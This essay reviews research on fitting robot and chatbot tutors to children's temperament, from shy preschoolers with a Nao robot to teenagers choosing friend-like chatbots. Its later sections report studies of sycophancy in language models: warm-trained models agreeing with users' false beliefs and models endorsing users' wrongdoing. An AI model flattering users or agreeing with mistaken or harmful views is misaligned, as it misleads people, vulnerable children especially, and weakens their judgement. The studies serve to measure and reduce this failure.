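Some of the Amsterdam explanations would no longer work. To show that Nao couldn't really converse, the experimenter had the child answer "pizza" when the robot had replies only for chips and pancakes, but a language model could respond to "pizza". Children may also already partly believe that the program has no feelings. In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, a 2026 study, children credited an AI called SmartBot with about as much ability to think and decide as a human teacher figure, but with less ability to experience things. Telling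 such a child that the program has no feelings corrects a belief she holds only weakly, and doesn't address her belief that the program knows what is best.

In the 2020 experiment, trust scores also varied much more among children who heard the explanations than among those who didn't, with standard deviations of 0.94 and 0.53. The same fourteen remarks seem to have shaken some children's trust badly and others' hardly at all. Van Straten and colleagues didn't measure temperament, so nobody knows how much trust a shy child like Maya would lose.

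## Robot tutors, shy children and personality matching

A few research teams have measured children's temperament and then watched them interact with a robot. In most of these experiments the robot behaved the same way with every child, so the results show how shy and bold children respond to a single manner. Other researchers gave robots a lively or a quiet personality and studied which people liked each one. Most of them worked with adults, and those who worked with children studied preferences and conversation, not learning.

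### Teaching colour words

*Do Shy Preschoolers Interact Differently When Learning Language With a Social Robot* (Tolksdorf, Viertel and Rohlfing, 2021) tested 28 German children aged four and five. The robot was a Nao, the same small humanoid that van Straten's group used in Amsterdam. Parents filled in a temperament questionnaire, and the researchers counted children as shy if they scored above the 75th percentile for their age and sex, which gave 10 shy children and 18 others.

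Each child came to the laboratory four times in two weeks with a parent, who stayed in the room but kept out of the lessons. Before the first lesson, an experimenter showed the family the robot while it was switched off, explained its noisy motors, and then had it play a short game of imitating animals. In each of the first three sessions, the robot told a story about its journey to the university, pausing to ask the child to lift a cloth from a picture on the wall and then naming the colour of the object underneath. The six colour words were unusual compounds such as *quittengelb*, or "quince yellow". After the third lesson and a five-minute break, the robot tested the child by going through a picture book and trying to elicit the new words. It repeated the test two or three days later. The experimenter operated the robot throughout but did not change its manner for shy children.

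The shy children showed less pleasure, with a median of 0.5 smiles and similar signs a minute, compared with 1.1 for the other children. They also remained more reserved through all the lessons and tests, although in an earlier pilot study by the same team the difference had disappeared after the first session. Shy children also frowned less in the second lesson and the second test. A tutor that watched faces through a camera and treated smiles as enjoyment and frowns as confusion would get little information from a child like Maya, and might classify her as bored or as coping.

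The researchers scored each test from 0 to 3, according to how much of each word the child produced and whether it made sense.

| Test | Shy children (median) | Other children (median) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| Second | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.16 |

Tolksdorf and colleagues conclude that the shy children started behind and then caught up, but their figures support this only weakly. The first difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance and the second missed it by more, yet the gap between the medians nearly doubled, from 0.13 to 0.24. With only ten shy children, a non-significant difference doesn't show that they had caught up.

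Better evidence comes from an analysis that used each child's exact shyness score. Shyer children improved more between the two tests when the researchers controlled for sentence comprehension (p = 0.04), but the link wasn't significant without that control (p = 0.11). A few children could have produced this link. The top score among the shy children rose from 1.52 to 2.54, while the top score among the others fell from 2.54 to 2.06.

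If shy children did catch up, they did so with a robot whose manner never changed. Tolksdorf and colleagues think the children had got used to being tested. They cite studies in which shy children did as well as others on vocabulary when their parents assessed them or when they took a test in a group. Shy children tended to do worse in studies that relied on a single test in an unfamiliar setting. A tutor that judged Maya by her first session could therefore spend weeks giving her work that was too easy. A tutor can avoid this by testing every child again before deciding, without knowing who is shy.

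The team also suggests that shy children may feel less judged by a robot than by an adult examiner, because the robot comes across as an equal. This experiment had no human teacher for comparison, but another by the same group did. In *Do shy children keep more distance from a social robot*, Tolksdorf, Viertel and colleagues (2021) measured how long children spent at various distances from a robot or a human during language lessons. Shy children stayed further away than bolder ones and behaved similarly with the robot and the human, so by this measure they did not find the robot easier to approach.

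Shy children may also need longer to act when a task changes. *How turn-timing can inform about becoming familiar with a task* (Tykhonenko, Tolksdorf and Rohlfing, 2024) measured how quickly 14 preschoolers did what a robot asked. By the second session, the children typically reached for the cloth more than three seconds before the robot finished speaking. In the third session, the robot asked them to do something new, to put the picture into its suitcase. The bolder children still started 2.7 seconds before the robot finished its request, but the shy children started only 0.6 seconds before. With so few children, this difference was not significant. *The relation between children's shyness and their contingent dialogical actions* (Tykhonenko, Tolksdorf and Rohlfing, 2026), a later analysis of 28 preschoolers, found that shyer children acted later, mainly in the first session, and that the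 effect faded in the second.

These results all come from one laboratory, and several of the studies probably include the same children, so they confirm one another less than they appear to. Tykhonenko and colleagues think an effective robot would need to adapt to shy children's timing. A simpler design would give every child a few extra seconds whenever the task is new, since a bold child who doesn't need them can start right away.

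### Other robots, other results

*The influence of individual characteristics on children's learning with a social robot* (Langer, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compared a robot with human instructors. Thirty-two American children aged five to seven did two puzzles, one with the robot and one with a human, arranging coloured shapes into a fox or a rabbit. A person in another room controlled the robot. The human instructors had trained for more than 30 hours to use only the robot's lines and gestures and to show about as much feeling as it did. The team hid one piece of each puzzle so that the child had to ask for help.

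Children looked at the robot 48 per cent of the time and at the human 34 per cent, and 93 per cent said afterwards that they would rather play again with the robot. But they took about as long to finish with either teacher. The comparison was hardly fair to the human, who had to behave like a machine.

Parents described their children's temperament on a detailed questionnaire, and the team compared 18 temperament scores with five measures of the child's behaviour with each instructor, which made 180 correlations. Even if temperament made no difference, about nine of them would pass the usual test of significance by chance. After the researchers corrected for this, only one correlation (−0.53) remained significant. Children who more readily notice faint sights and sounds glanced less often at a research assistant in the corner while they worked with the robot. They may have picked up enough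 from the robot's cues, or the puzzle may have absorbed them.

No link with shyness remained significant after the correction. Shyer children tended to talk less to the human (a correlation of −0.36) and slightly less to the robot (−0.21). In a sample of 32, the difference between those two figures could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that shy children will open up to machines.

Other researchers have found links that Langer and colleagues did not. *Individual differences and young children's engagement with a social robot* (Barry, Neumann and Neumann, 2025, in *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans*) extends the work on shyness to anxiety and broader traits. In the study, 66 preschoolers played Simon Says with a robot and answered its questions. Children high in surgency, the active and sociable side of temperament, talked to it more. Children with more generalised anxiety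 showed less pleasure. The researchers also measured social anxiety, which is closer to shyness, but they don't highlight any link with it.

A study at a Dutch science festival found the opposite. In *Child's Personality and Self-Disclosures to a Robot Persona "In-The-Wild"* (Neerincx, Li and colleagues, 2023), 76 children, aged nine on average, talked to a Nao robot about the Covid pandemic, and the more extraverted children said less. Each extra point on a five-point extraversion scale went with about 45 fewer words, and the children said only about 82 words on average. They were older than the children in Barry's study, and the robot asked them about illness and worry instead of playing a game. Either difference might explain the reversal, but nobody has tested which.

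If a program learned from one of these studies that talkative children are outgoing, it would misclassify children in the other. Maya might talk a lot to a tutor that asked about something she cared about, but say very little during a game.

### How many children a study needs

Most of these conflicts are less surprising once the size of the samples is taken into account. A study's power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. For a correlation *r*, a standard approximation gives the number of children they need:

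n = 3 + (2.80 ÷ z)², where z = ½ ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)]

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, and 0.84, the extra margin for 80 per cent power. For a correlation of 0.2, z is 0.203, and the formula gives 194 children. Solving the formula for the correlation instead gives the smallest one that a study of a given size can reliably detect.

| Study | Children | Smallest correlation with 80% power |
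|---|---|---|
| Tykhonenko and colleagues (2024) | 14 | 0.69 |
| Tolksdorf and colleagues (word learning) | 28 | 0.51 |
| Langer and colleagues | 32 | 0.48 |
| Barry and colleagues | 66 | 0.34 |
| A study able to detect a modest link | 194 | 0.20 |

A correlation of 0.5 between a parent's questionnaire and a child's behaviour on one or two afternoons would be remarkably high, because it would mean that temperament accounted for a quarter of the variation in behaviour. A correlation of 0.2, which accounts for 4 per cent, is more realistic, but a study of 28 children has only about a one-in-six chance of detecting it.

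Small studies also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 28 children, a correlation has to reach about 0.37 to count as statistically significant. If the true correlation is 0.2, any study of that size that detects it will report at least 0.37, nearly double the true figure. Tolksdorf and colleagues found a correlation of 0.38 between shyness and improvement, just above that threshold.

The formula also resolves one apparent contradiction. Langer and colleagues say they did not replicate earlier evidence that children high in surgency talk more to a robot. But they found a correlation of 0.17 between surgency and talking, in the expected direction, and would have needed far more than 32 children to distinguish that from zero. Their result is compatible with both Barry and colleagues' result and no effect, so designers can learn little from it. The festival result is harder to reconcile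 because it was statistically significant in the opposite direction.

### Like or unlike

Even if researchers knew exactly how shy children behave with a robot, a designer would still have to choose the robot's personality. Psychologists have two theories of attraction that could guide the choice. Under similarity-attraction, people are drawn to others who resemble them in personality, attitudes or interests, which suggests matching the tutor to Maya. Complementarity suggests a contrasting tutor, because it says people are drawn to those whose traits balance their own, as when someone who likes to lead gets on with someone who prefers to follow. Research on human relationships supports similarity much more often.

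In *Can Robots Manifest Personality*, Lee and colleagues tested the two rules with AIBO, Sony's robot dog. From about 200 students, they picked 24 clear introverts and 24 clear extroverts. They programmed one version of the dog to be subdued and another to be outgoing, with a louder, higher and faster voice, wider movements and more flashing lights. Each student spent 25 minutes with one version, giving it commands such as "dance" and "shake paw", and then rated it on scales from 1 to 10.

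| Rating | Introverts, quiet dog | Introverts, lively dog | Extroverts, quiet dog | Extroverts, lively dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 3.85 | 5.67 | 5.35 | 4.20 |
| Social attraction | 2.89 | 3.69 | 3.03 | 1.52 |
| Enjoyment | 6.10 | 7.10 | 6.41 | 5.22 |

On every measure, students preferred the dog whose personality was unlike their own, although the difference in enjoyment was not statistically significant by the usual standard. They also felt more strongly that this dog was a real social partner, which seemed to explain the other differences.

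The experiment had only twelve people in each combination, so it could reliably detect only an effect about as large as the one it found for intelligence. The researchers also left out students whose personality scores were ambiguous, which made any effect easier to see, and many children would score in that middle range. A dog that obeys commands also relates to its user very differently from a tutor, which sets the tasks and says when an answer is wrong.

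A later experiment suggests that neither rule holds for everyone. Craenen, Deshmukh and colleagues, in *Do We Really Like Robots that Match our Personality*, showed 30 adults 45 gestures by Pepper, a humanoid robot. The gestures were five basic ones, such as pointing and cheering, each at three speeds and three sizes. After each gesture, the observers rated the robot's personality on five traits and judged qualities such as how likeable, intelligent and safe it seemed. They also rated their own personality on the same traits. For each gesture the team then calculated the distance between the two personalities:

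d = √[(s₁ − a₁)² + (s₂ − a₂)² + … + (s₅ − a₅)²]

Here *s* is the observer's own score on a trait and *a* is the score the observer gave the robot. An observer whose ratings rose as the distance shrank was following the similarity rule.

For 24 of the 30 observers, distance and ratings were significantly related in a consistent direction. Of these, 15 favoured a robot like themselves and nine favoured one unlike themselves. Two more observers gave mixed results and four showed no effect. On extraversion, the trait closest to shyness, only eight of the 18 observers who showed an effect favoured a robot like themselves. Craenen and colleagues point out that opposite preferences could cancel out in an average, which may be why earlier experiments disagreed.

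The observers' ratings may not have been independent, though. Someone who liked a gesture may have credited the robot with other good qualities, such as calmness. If two observers rated the robot calm because they liked it, the one who felt calm would seem to prefer a similar personality, and the one who felt nervous would seem to prefer a complementary one. Some of the difference between the two groups could therefore reflect how people see themselves rather than attraction to the robot's personality.

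### Robots with a personality for children

Studies with children are fewer and no more conclusive. *Why Children prefer Extrovert or Introvert Robots* (2019), a pilot study, had 22 children compare two robots with different personalities. When the children explained their choice, they mainly mentioned the robot's voice and whether they thought it was a boy or a girl. *Should I be introvert or extrovert* (2022) used the same method with 46 participants, and an answer sheet published with it suggests they were also children. This time the results supported similarity-attraction, but no demographic characteristic predicted who would show it.

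The pilot study suggests a practical problem with making a robot seem outgoing. Designers raise its voice, speed it up and enlarge its gestures, and a child may like or dislike any of these for reasons unrelated to personality. Children may also miss the intended personality. *Getting acquainted* (Ligthart, Neerincx and Hindriks, 2022) cites a mimicking game in which children couldn't tell an introverted robot from an extraverted one. At the Dutch festival, Neerincx and colleagues gave one robot a human-like manner and another a mechanical one, with bleeps and stiff arms, and the children's ratings of the two did not differ significantly.

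Earlier attempts to adapt a robot to a child's extraversion had produced mixed results. Ligthart and colleagues tried again while developing a Nao companion to distract children with cancer during stressful treatment, which they tested first on healthy schoolchildren. They changed several aspects of the robot's behaviour together to make an energetic version, intended for extraverted children, and a calm version, intended for introverted children. Seventy-five children aged eight to eleven took part in the experiment evaluating the two versions.

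The robot was meant to get acquainted with the children, so the researchers studied how much the children told it about themselves. The team reports that a suitable personality profile created more rapport and comfort between child and robot. Children who felt similar to the robot also told it more intimate things. Both results are possible without matching the robot's personality to the child's, because a profile can make children in general more comfortable, and a child may feel similar to a robot that says it likes chocolate too. Neerincx and colleagues cite another experiment in which children said more to a less energetic robot that waited before responding, which also suggests a good default manner for all children.

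More intimate conversation isn't clearly a benefit in a tutor, either. A hospital companion may need to gain a child's trust quickly, but Maya's maths tutor doesn't need her to confide in it. Van Straten's later experiment suggests that a robot that seems similar to a child also makes the child feel closer to it.

Some of the robot's other features would help a quiet child more directly. Ligthart and colleagues found that speech recognition errors made children's disclosures less intimate. To work around these errors, their robot let a child press one of its feet for yes and the other for no if it had twice failed to understand an answer. It also paired simple questions with open-ended ones. Any child can use the foot buttons, including a shy one who speaks too softly for the microphone.

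### What the classroom robot personalised

The evidence is stronger for personalising the lesson. Baxter and colleagues (2017), in *Robot Education Peers in a Situated Primary School Study*, put a robot in each of two matched classrooms for two weeks, without researchers supervising. Children used the robots as learning companions for a familiar subject and a new one. Both classes learned, but the class whose robot personalised its behaviour learned more of the new subject.

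That robot personalised its language, for example by using the child's name, and moved in response to the child. It also adjusted its own performance in the shared tasks to the child's. The researchers didn't match its personality to the child's temperament, so a timid child and a bold child with the same results would have had much the same robot.

The experiment can't show which of these changes helped, because the robot made them all together. It also compared only two classes, so differences between the teachers or the children could have contributed to the result. But adjusting a task to a child's performance is a familiar teaching method, and it is easy to see how it could help. Langer and colleagues cite further studies in which robots improved learning by adapting to children's knowledge, attention, working memory or facial expressions. All of these except facial expressions are closely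 related to the task, and a tutor can check them repeatedly by setting another problem.

*Meta-Analyzing the Impacts of Social Robots on Children's Social and Emotional Development* found that the robot's role was the only feature that made a significant difference to children's social and emotional gains, and that robots in "adaptive roles" did best. But a role is the part a robot plays in an activity, so this doesn't show that a shy child needs a shy robot or a bold one. The finding also may not apply to maths tutors, because the outcomes were social and emotional.

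### Testing a match

A trial of personality matching needs both shy and bold children. A company could randomly assign half of each group to a quiet tutor and half to a lively one, with both tutors giving the same sums and the same help. It would then calculate how much better the shy children did with the quiet tutor than with the lively one, and subtract the same difference for the bold children.

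Testing whether a quiet tutor's advantage is larger for shy children than for bold ones takes many more children than an ordinary comparison, because each advantage is a difference between two averages, each with its own margin of error. A study needs about 200 children to detect a difference of 0.4 of a standard deviation between two equal groups with 80 per cent power. It needs about 785, half of them shy and half bold, to detect that the quiet tutor's advantage is 0.4 of a standard deviation larger for shy children. If only one child in five is shy, the total rises to about 1,230. No laboratory experiment with a robot has included close to that many children.

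A company with a popular tutoring app could easily reach the children needed for a trial. It could also give each child the quiet tutor for some weeks and the lively one for others, in random order. Each child would then serve as her own comparison, so the trial would need fewer children. The company should measure how many sums the children can later do without help. Measuring only which tutor they liked would repeat the weakness of the robot experiments on a larger scale.

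The company would also have to find out which children are shy. It could ask parents, as nearly all these researchers did, or have the program infer shyness from behaviour. Langer and colleagues suggest that robots might one day profile their users' temperaments and choose a style of interaction to suit, while acknowledging ethical concerns. Tolksdorf and colleagues are more doubtful. They consider it an open ethical question whether technology should infer a child's temperament automatically, and would prefer to help teachers plan lessons in which every child can take part. The practical objection is at least as strong for now, because even with an accurate profile of Maya, a designer couldn't tell from these experiments whether she would learn more from a quiet tutor or a lively one.

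## Teenagers offered a friend-like or a plainly artificial chatbot

A designer who can't predict whether a quiet or a lively manner would suit Maya could let her choose, or have the program learn from what she seems to like. An American experiment with adolescents suggests which children would then get the most friend-like chatbot.

Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, recruited 284 parent-child pairs online, with children aged 11 to 15. About 94 per cent of the children had used a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, and 58 per cent had used a companion app.

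### Two replies to a bad day

Parents and children separately read two short conversations between a student and a chatbot, in random order. In both, a group has ignored the student's ideas for a school project. The chatbot encourages the student to raise the problem with the group, and the student decides to try the next day.

The "relational" chatbot talks like a close friend. It tells the student, "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime," and ends by promising support whatever happens. The "transparent" chatbot is kind but plainly artificial. It says, "While AI doesn't experience feelings, it knows being ignored can be upsetting," and adds that many students feel the same way. After each conversation, the children rated the chatbot from 1 to 5.

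| Children's rating | Relational | Transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Likeability | 4.38 | 3.77 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Kim and colleagues report significant differences on every measure except helpfulness (p = 0.08), and conclude that the children found both chatbots similarly helpful. The average ratings make this doubtful. They differ by 0.41 for helpfulness, which is more than the difference for trust and, with 284 children rating both chatbots, more than three standard errors. The team's test adjusted for characteristics such as age, which may have hidden the difference. Designers therefore shouldn't assume that children will find a plainly artificial chatbot as useful as a friend-like one.

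Closeness differed most between the two chatbots. In the first Amsterdam experiment with the Nao robot, by contrast, children felt almost as close to the robot after hearing that it had no feelings. But only the experimenter's remarks changed in that study, while the robot's lines stayed friendly. Kim's transparent chatbot also lacked the friendly tone, the word "I" and the promises, so its honesty about being a machine may not have caused the difference in closeness. Kim's experiment did not include a chatbot that was both warm and open about being a machine.

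### Which children chose the friend

Among the adolescents, 67 per cent preferred the relational chatbot, 14 per cent preferred the transparent one, and 19 per cent thought them equally good. Parents choosing for their child were more cautious, with 53 per cent preferring the relational chatbot, 29 per cent preferring the transparent one, and 18 per cent thinking them equally good. These figures exclude people who were unsure or wanted neither chatbot. Twenty-seven adolescents, nearly one in ten, wanted neither.

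The researchers then compared the children's wellbeing. The children reported their own stress and anxiety, and parents rated family relationships. On each scale, 50 is the average for a reference population and 10 points is one standard deviation.

| Measure | Preferred relational | Preferred transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 51.3 | 44.9 |
| Stress | 55.8 | 51.6 |
| Quality of family relationships | 46.6 | 51.9 |

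Children who preferred the relational chatbot also had worse relationships with other children than those who liked both equally. Symptoms of depression did not differ significantly, and the evidence on social isolation was unclear.

Kim and colleagues found that the relational style appealed more, on average, to vulnerable adolescents, but the link was weak. The children who preferred the relational chatbot were about as anxious as the reference population, while the roughly 35 who preferred the transparent one were unusually calm. Preference accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in anxiety and in family relationships. Boys also rated the relational chatbot slightly higher than girls did, although girls reported more stress and anxiety. Preferring a friendly chatbot is therefore normal at this age and an unreliable sign that a child is in difficulty.

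The experiment doesn't show that the relational style harms anyone, either. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), a review of research on young people's wellbeing, says the result suggests a higher risk of emotional reliance, but Kim and colleagues did not measure reliance. The children read a stranger's conversation once and said which chatbot they would rather use. If they had used the relational chatbot themselves, they might have tired of its sympathy after a week, or come to depend on it. A single survey also can't show whether distress makes children want a friendlier chatbot, since previous chatbot use might have affected both their distress and their preference.

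Distress and poor relationships differ from temperament. Maya could be shy and still have a close family and one good friend, while a bold classmate could be miserable because his parents are separating. Inhibited children are more likely to become anxious, so shy children might well tend to prefer the relational style, but the team didn't measure shyness.

### Learning from what a child likes

A companion app could try several tones with each child and keep whichever gets longer replies or better ratings. If children responded to live chatbots as they did to Kim's transcripts, the app would give the relational style to about 169 of the 204 who preferred one style to the other. On average, those 169 would be more anxious than the rest and have weaker family ties. The app would therefore sort children partly by vulnerability, even if the company never asked about it or tried to single out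 anxious children.

Such an app could repeat the mistake of Bobby's parents by dropping every question that made Maya hesitate. A child's preference is still worth knowing. Maya may prefer a friendly chatbot because it makes a hard conversation possible, and a program that ignored her dislike of a harsh tone would be a bad one. But a high rating or a long session doesn't show whether the chatbot is helping her talk to her classmates or avoid them.

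### What a lonely teenager may gain

The best argument for a warm chatbot is that some teenagers have nobody else to confide in. *AI Is Turning Too Human* (2026), a study of teenagers' own accounts, quotes one who used the companion app Character.AI because they had "no one else to talk to". In the survey that Michael Robb described to Children and Screens, a third of teenagers who used AI companions had chosen one over a person for a serious conversation. If such a teenager closes a chatbot because it is too stiff, they may tell no one. A warmer one could at least suggest an adult who might help.

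There is also some evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which talking to one eased loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The effect seemed to come from users feeling heard. In another study, exchanging daily texts with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting an AI companion did, though the human partners had first met briefly face to face. For a teenager with no one to text, however, the realistic alternative to the chatbot may be no conversation at all.

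*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower wellbeing. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites research in which heavy, dependent use worsened loneliness, particularly in people who already had little human support. A warm companion may therefore do the most harm to the teenagers who have the strongest case for one. One teenager in *AI Is Turning Too Human* felt praised and appreciated by chatbots, then concluded that it had been like "talking to a mirror".

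The effect of a warm chatbot depends largely on what it encourages. Kim's relational chatbot was affectionate but urged the student to speak to the group, so it offered comfort without the accommodation that keeps anxiety going. Its promise to be available at any time is harder to defend, because it gives the student a reason to come back that is unrelated to the project. A designer could remove that promise and keep the chatbot's sympathetic tone.

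### When warmth costs accuracy

Warmth is riskier if it changes the content of a reply as well as the tone. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested five language models for this effect. They instructed another model to make ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations warmer without changing the facts or meaning. They trained each of the five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the original and warm versions the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

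| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user who is feeling down suggests that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees. This sycophancy was worst when users were both emotional and wrong, which is when a struggling pupil most needs correction.

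Training in any style can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same conversations. Those models were about as accurate as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth caused the loss of accuracy. Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, had smaller and less consistent effects. That is somewhat reassuring, because instructions are the most likely way to adapt a chatbot to one child.

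The result partly reflects how Ibrahim and colleagues defined warmth. Their warm style included validating language as well as empathy and informality, and validation is already close to agreement. The models also date from 2024. The warm versions did about as well as the originals on a standard test of maths word problems, which is encouraging for a maths tutor. But that test doesn't measure how a model responds to a dejected child who insists on a wrong answer, such as 43 − 17 = 34.

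### When a chatbot takes the user's side

A tutor can check Maya's subtraction against an answer key, but no such key exists for her quarrel with a friend. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports how often 11 models took the user's side in such cases. On about 3,000 requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned to do in 39 per cent of cases, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. The models also sided with the writer in 51 per cent of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

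The study is best known for finding that AI endorsed users 49 per cent more often than people did. According to Stanford University (2026), that figure is an average for the advice requests and the Reddit posts. For a third set of 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as lying or forging a signature, the models' endorsement rate was 47 per cent, which is a simple rate rather than a comparison with people. Some accounts nevertheless apply the 49 per cent figure to harmful conduct. One is the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a California bill that would restrict flattery by children's chatbots.

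Cheng and colleagues calculated the 47 per cent using only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the act. For a typical model, that was about 1,400 of the 6,560, so clear endorsements made up roughly a tenth of all its replies to these statements. Many of the excluded replies may have endorsed the act indirectly, for instance by helping without comment.

The team then tested how flattery affects people in three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unacceptable. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants only imagined a conflict and read a single reply, their willingness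 to repair it fell by 21 to 28 per cent.

These experiments had no neutral chatbot, so they can't show how much of the difference came from one version's flattery and how much from the other's criticism. They also measured adults' intentions, not their actions, and the participants' average age was 38. A twelve-year-old might be easier to persuade, or might ignore the chatbot and make up with her friend at break. Still, the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which a child in a quarrel may need help to see.

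Participants also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. A company that adapted its chatbot to these adults' ratings would have made it worse at helping them repair their relationships. Kim's experiment showed the same problem, but with weaker evidence of harm.

In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies. A reply that endorsed the user had the same effect on people's judgement whether it was warm and personal or neutral and machine-like. This fits Ibrahim's result if warmth does harm mainly by making a model more likely to agree with users, which misleads them. It also means that a plainly artificial manner gives little protection against misleading agreement. A chatbot could remind Maya in every message that it has no feelings and still convince her that her friend was entirely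 to blame.

### Warm replies that disagree

Later research suggests that models can be warm without flattering, though current ones don't do this reliably. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute Ibrahim's explanation. They trained three models on warm and unaltered versions of nearly 16,000 conversations of the kind Ibrahim used. The unaltered versions did about as much damage as the warm ones, or more. This conflicts with Ibrahim's cold-training result, perhaps because Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, so any training changed the models more.

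In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues used training examples closer to the tasks in their tests. They trained one version of each model to be warm about everything and another to vary its tone with the subject: direct for maths, firm when the user pressed for agreement, and warm for emotional support. This time, constant warmth did little harm to maths scores. But on a test of whether a model stands by its neutral answers under pressure, the always-warm versions scored 27, 22 and 55 per cent, compared with 42, 51 and 62 per cent for the versions with a varied tone. Although the paper's title says empathy is not to blame, these results suggest that constant warmth still makes models somewhat less honest.

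The team also tried changing the tone through instructions alone. As the instructions to GPT-4o-mini became warmer, the share of maths problems it solved fell from 91.5 to 84.6 per cent. An instruction to be warm about feelings and direct about facts avoided nearly all of that loss. Another model, Llama, did better at maths with a warm instruction. No instruction came close to removing sycophancy. On a test designed to provoke it, GPT-4o-mini still gave sycophantic answers 89 per cent of the time with the best instruction, and Llama 77 per cent.

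Some tests treat any sympathy from a chatbot as a failure. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) scores sympathy and accuracy separately. In its example, a user believes the Earth is flat and has just been humiliated for saying so. A good reply holds firm about the Earth and takes the humiliation seriously. The researchers ran eight models through 500 scenarios in which a simulated user kept pressing over five messages. The models tended to give way, and when told to put accuracy first they became cold and dismissive. The researchers had favoured scenarios that another model had already failed, so failures should be rarer in everyday conversation. But the result means a developer can't fix a flattering companion just by telling it to be accurate.

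Adapting the tone to the message worked best in Shi's experiments, and it requires no theory about the user's personality. If Maya types 34, the tutor can say plainly that the answer is wrong and help her try again. If she writes that her friend ignored her at lunch, it can say that this sounds painful, point out that she doesn't yet know why it happened, and suggest asking her friend. A bolder child who sent the same messages could get the same replies.

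A company could still let Maya choose the jokes, pace and length of the replies, and let the program learn these preferences from her reactions. But it should not let her reactions determine whether the program corrects her, discusses her friend's side of a quarrel or encourages her to talk to someone else, because she may need a reply she doesn't like.

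## Two language-model systems designed to fit the individual child

Two research teams have built systems that rely on information about what a child is usually like, unlike a tutor that only adjusts its tone to the latest message. PediaMind-R1 takes an infant's temperament as given and advises the parent. DinoCompanion, a dinosaur-shaped robot, talks directly to the child and adapts to the child's attachment, meaning how the child has learned to seek comfort from a caregiver.

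### Advice for the parent

*PediaMind-R1* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model designed to answer questions about children under three. The parent describes a problem and labels the child's temperament as easy, difficult or slow to warm up (Thomas and Chess's three categories), or as "mixed" if the child fits none of them. The model doesn't assess the child's temperament, so a parent who picks the wrong label gets advice for a different sort of child.

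The advice follows a guide that the team compiled for each category. Parents of a difficult child should stay calm and keep to a predictable routine, perhaps with a picture chart of the day. Parents of a slow-to-warm-up child should let the child stay beside them and watch a new activity before joining in. For mixed children, the guide mostly doesn't rely on the categories and recommends judging each situation separately and switching strategies as needed.

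The team started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and trained it on 1,215 questions of the kind parents ask, each with a temperament label and a worked answer. A larger model, DeepSeek-R1, had written the answers using the guide, and experts checked a tenth of them. The team then used reinforcement learning, with 2,646 further scenarios. The model wrote four replies at a time, and each reply could earn one point for following the required format, one for reasoning that agreed with the guide, and up to one for relevance. The training compared each reply's reward *r* with those of the other replies in its group:

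A = (r − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If the four replies score 3, 2, 2 and 1 points, their values of *A* are about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes replies like the best one more likely and replies like the worst one less likely. The points don't depend on whether the advice helped a child.

Zhang and colleagues tested the model with 200 multiple-choice questions. Three specialists, in developmental psychology, children's nursing and AI, also rated its answers to 100 scenarios on a scale from 0 to 1, without knowing which version of the model had written them.

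| Version | Multiple-choice score | Knowledge | Psychological fit | Suitability for care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55% | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| After training on worked answers | 62% | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| After both kinds of training | 67% | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

The specialists saw a large improvement in the model's psychological fit but little in its knowledge, so it seems mainly to have learned to reason in terms of temperament. Reinforcement learning raised the multiple-choice score by only ten correct answers, which could be chance, and the team ran no significance tests.

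A model may be able to answer the multiple-choice questions without the temperament label. In the published example, a slow-to-warm-up child hides in a bedroom when guests arrive. The parent can wait and gently invite the child to join, insist that the child come out at once, or leave the child alone. The first answer is correct, but it would be sensible for almost any toddler. The team could have checked whether the labels mattered by asking the same questions with the labels removed or swapped. If the answers stayed the same, the model would be giving good general advice rather than tailoring it to temperament.

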